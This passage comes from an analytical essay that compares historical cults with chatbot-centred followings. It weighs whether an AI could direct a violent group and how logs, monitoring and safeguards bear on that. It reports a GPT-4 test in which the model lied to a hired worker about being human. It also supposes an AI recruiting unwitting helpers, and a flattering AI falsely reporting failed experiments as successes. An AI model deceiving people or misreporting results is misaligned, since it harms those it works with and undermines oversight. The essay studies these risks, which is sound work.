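Aum's first murderers were bound together because any of them could send the others to prison by confessing. A user who commits a crime at a chatbot's suggestion has no accomplice who could watch him or confess. He may fear that the record of the conversation will come out, but that gives him little reason to commit another crime for the chatbot and may even give him a reason to stop using it.

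An AI's lack of an inner circle is probably a greater obstacle. Jones and Manson both relied on aides to turn their wishes into action. The typical Spiralist "dyad", as users called it, was one person and one chatbot. Spiralists could exchange texts in online communities, but strangers in a chat room cannot easily do what commune members do for one another, such as raising each other's children or noticing who missed dinner.

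An AI could partly replace an inner circle by running many copies of itself, which could do the planning and correspondence that Jones needed Carolyn Layton and others for. The copies might also be less likely to defect than human aides like Deborah Layton, who did. In the human cases, though, the inner circle mattered most at the moment of violence, when somebody had to be physically present and go first. When Linda Kasabian and Kerry Noble each backed out of planned killings, nobody with them was ready to take over. A person acting for a chatbot would usually be alone at that point and could go home.

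### Helpers who do not know whom they serve

Many people in Aum's weapons plants did not know what they were making, but Aum still had to recruit them, house them and keep them from leaving. An AI with access to money could in principle give parts of a task to people who had never heard of any cause and thought they were working for an ordinary customer. Using workers who do not know what their work is for requires no charisma, and it is the condition an AI would meet most easily.

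There is a small precedent from a safety test done before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. When the model asked an online worker to do a task, the worker asked whether it was a robot, and it said it was a person with poor eyesight. Researchers had set up the test and were helping the model, so this shows only that a model could tell a helper a convincing lie, not that it could organise a workforce.

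Unknowing helpers are also limited in what they will do. They might deliver a parcel, but they would not agree to stab a lawyer, and they have no reason to keep quiet if something looks wrong. Contractors and suppliers keep invoices, and some must check their customers. Aum avoided this scrutiny by using believers. A conspiracy that relied on strangers would probably be easier to expose than Aum, although it would also be easier to assemble.

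### Whether AI supplies missing skill

Aum had money and willing scientists but lacked people with the right laboratory experience. Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that extremists who wanted mass casualties have usually been held back more by a lack of capability than of motivation, and that the leading AI models are starting to narrow that capability gap. Aum's biological programme fits the first claim well, and a chatbot might have answered some of the questions its staff could not safely ask outsiders.

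Chatbots sometimes give answers they should refuse. When Tech Against Terrorism launched a benchmark at the United Nations in July 2026, it reported that many models had given meaningful help with bombs or mass-casualty attacks in response to simple questions. Three in five models failed the test, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. This is good evidence that many models have weak safeguards. It is weaker evidence of the models' skill, because an answer they should have refused to give may still be wrong, incomplete or unusable by a beginner.

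The best way to test whether AI helps with practical work is to give it to some beginners and not to others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks, some with chatbots and the internet and the rest with only the internet. About 5 percent of the chatbot group and 7 percent of the others completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit.

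That result supports the view that tacit knowledge is still a barrier, since better instructions did not make many novices competent in the laboratory. But it concerns models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the best ones. Some researchers, including those at RAND mentioned earlier, no longer trust this barrier to hold. In May 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, put stricter protections on a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's reply that new tools require new expertise has probably become less convincing as the tools have become easier to use.

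Technical advice would not have stopped Aum's managers from exaggerating their progress to please Asahara. An AI leading such a project would also have to rely on its human helpers' reports, and if it were inclined to flatter, it might tell them that a failed experiment had succeeded. A human-led group using a flattering chatbot could likewise be misled about its progress. A more candid AI could correct the group's mistakes, which is a reason for concern about capable models whose safeguards fail.

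### A leader that a company can switch off

Jones's slurred speech and Di Mambro's kidney failure helped bring on their groups' final crises. Applewhite seems to have come to believe that he was dying and had to take his followers with him. A chatbot has no body to fail, and it cannot come to believe this about itself. Its position might still be precarious, because the company that runs it can change its character overnight or withdraw it.

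When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested, and many said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. With some 800 million weekly users, even a fraction of a percent was a very large number of people. A campaign called Keep4o tried to save the model. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model* says that some users sent death threats to OpenAI employees in the chatbot's own words. That claim comes from a forum post drafted with AI help, so it needs better support.

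The withdrawal of a model could be more dangerous than the death of a prophet, because everyone attached to the model loses it on the same day and knows who is responsible. Many Spiralist personas described the end of a conversation as something like death, and users saved texts that were supposed to let a persona reappear later. People who believed that a company was about to kill a conscious friend would have an enemy, a deadline and a grievance, much as the Peoples Temple did when it feared losing John Victor Stoen.

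But nothing like the Solar Temple's later deaths seems to have followed so far. The campaigners petitioned, complained and cancelled subscriptions, as dissatisfied customers ordinarily do. They could also recreate something similar on another model. As with Chen Tao's members, having an alternative may have made the loss easier to bear.

### Company logs and monitoring

Asahara gave his most important orders in private, and investigators had to reconstruct them from testimony years later. Most chatbots run on a company's computers, which usually keep a record of each conversation. A chatbot that directed a violent group would therefore leave better evidence than almost any human leader has. The company could also interrupt the chatbot without a police siege.

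But someone has to act on the record. According to Windeler and Rice, OpenAI's safety team recommended reporting the future attacker in the Tumbler Ridge case, but the company did not contact local police. Much as with Deborah Layton's warning about Jonestown, the information had reached an organisation that could have passed it on.

Companies have a reason to hesitate, because attackers are extremely rare among their users. Suppose that 1,000 of a billion users are preparing an attack. Suppose too that an automated system catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 900 attackers and about a million innocent people, so the chance that a flagged user is an attacker would be

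900 ÷ (900 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.0009

or less than one in a thousand. Reporting all of them would overwhelm the police and expose a million people's private thoughts. Having trained staff read the flagged conversations first would cause less harm and might leave a few thousand serious cases, for which a call to the police would make more sense. These numbers are invented, but any system that looks for something this rare will have the same difficulty.

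Monitoring can also harm people who are not dangerous. Someone with violent thoughts may talk to a chatbot because it seems private, and might otherwise tell nobody. If users expect every dark remark to reach the police, some will stop talking about such thoughts, even to a chatbot that would have encouraged them to get help. *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (Czerwinsky and Macdonald, 2026) calls for safety measures and regulation to follow more closely how extremists actually use these tools. That would at least help reviewers decide which conversations matter.

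Company logs do not cover models that people download and run themselves. Tech Against Terrorism opposes banning such models but thinks developers and distributors should test them and build in safeguards before release.

### Safeguards and rival models

Chatbot safeguards differ greatly between companies. In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten popular chatbots by posing as thirteen-year-old boys planning school shootings, assassinations and synagogue bombings. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that eight of the ten were willing to help. Across all the chatbots, about 75 percent of responses gave some help and only 12 percent discouraged violence, but Claude discouraged it in 76 percent of its responses. This gap shows that companies can build chatbots that discourage violence, though most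 had not done so by late 2025.

The gap also means that a person drawn into a delusion by one chatbot can get a different opinion from another, which residents of Jonestown could not do. One man who described falling into a trance-like state with his chatbot for about three months said that models designed to reason step by step tended to drop the persona he had been talking to. This is one person's recollection, and he also found that the persona carried over to several other companies' models. Competition between chatbots helps only if people want a second opinion or the rival model gives one without being asked.

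Chatbots can also weaken extreme beliefs. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, more than 2,000 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. The participants had agreed to take part, and probably few were close to violence. But Arnold and Tabor had some success with a similar approach at Waco.

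### How hard it is for human leaders

Asahara ordered a murder about five years after opening a yoga school, and Jones carried out a collective suicide about five years after first raising the idea. Both men worked on the same followers almost every day for years. GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for less than two years, and Spiralism became publicly known only in the second year.

Even with that much time and devotion, most charismatic leaders never bring their followers to kill. The rough estimate for new religions was 1 percent, and those groups had meeting places, shared money and members who knew each other. A following of separate people with separate chatbots has fewer of the conditions that made Jonestown possible, so its chance of collective violence is presumably lower. That inference is based on how people use chatbots now, and it would be much weaker for a settlement where people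 lived together, shared property and all took instruction from the same AI.
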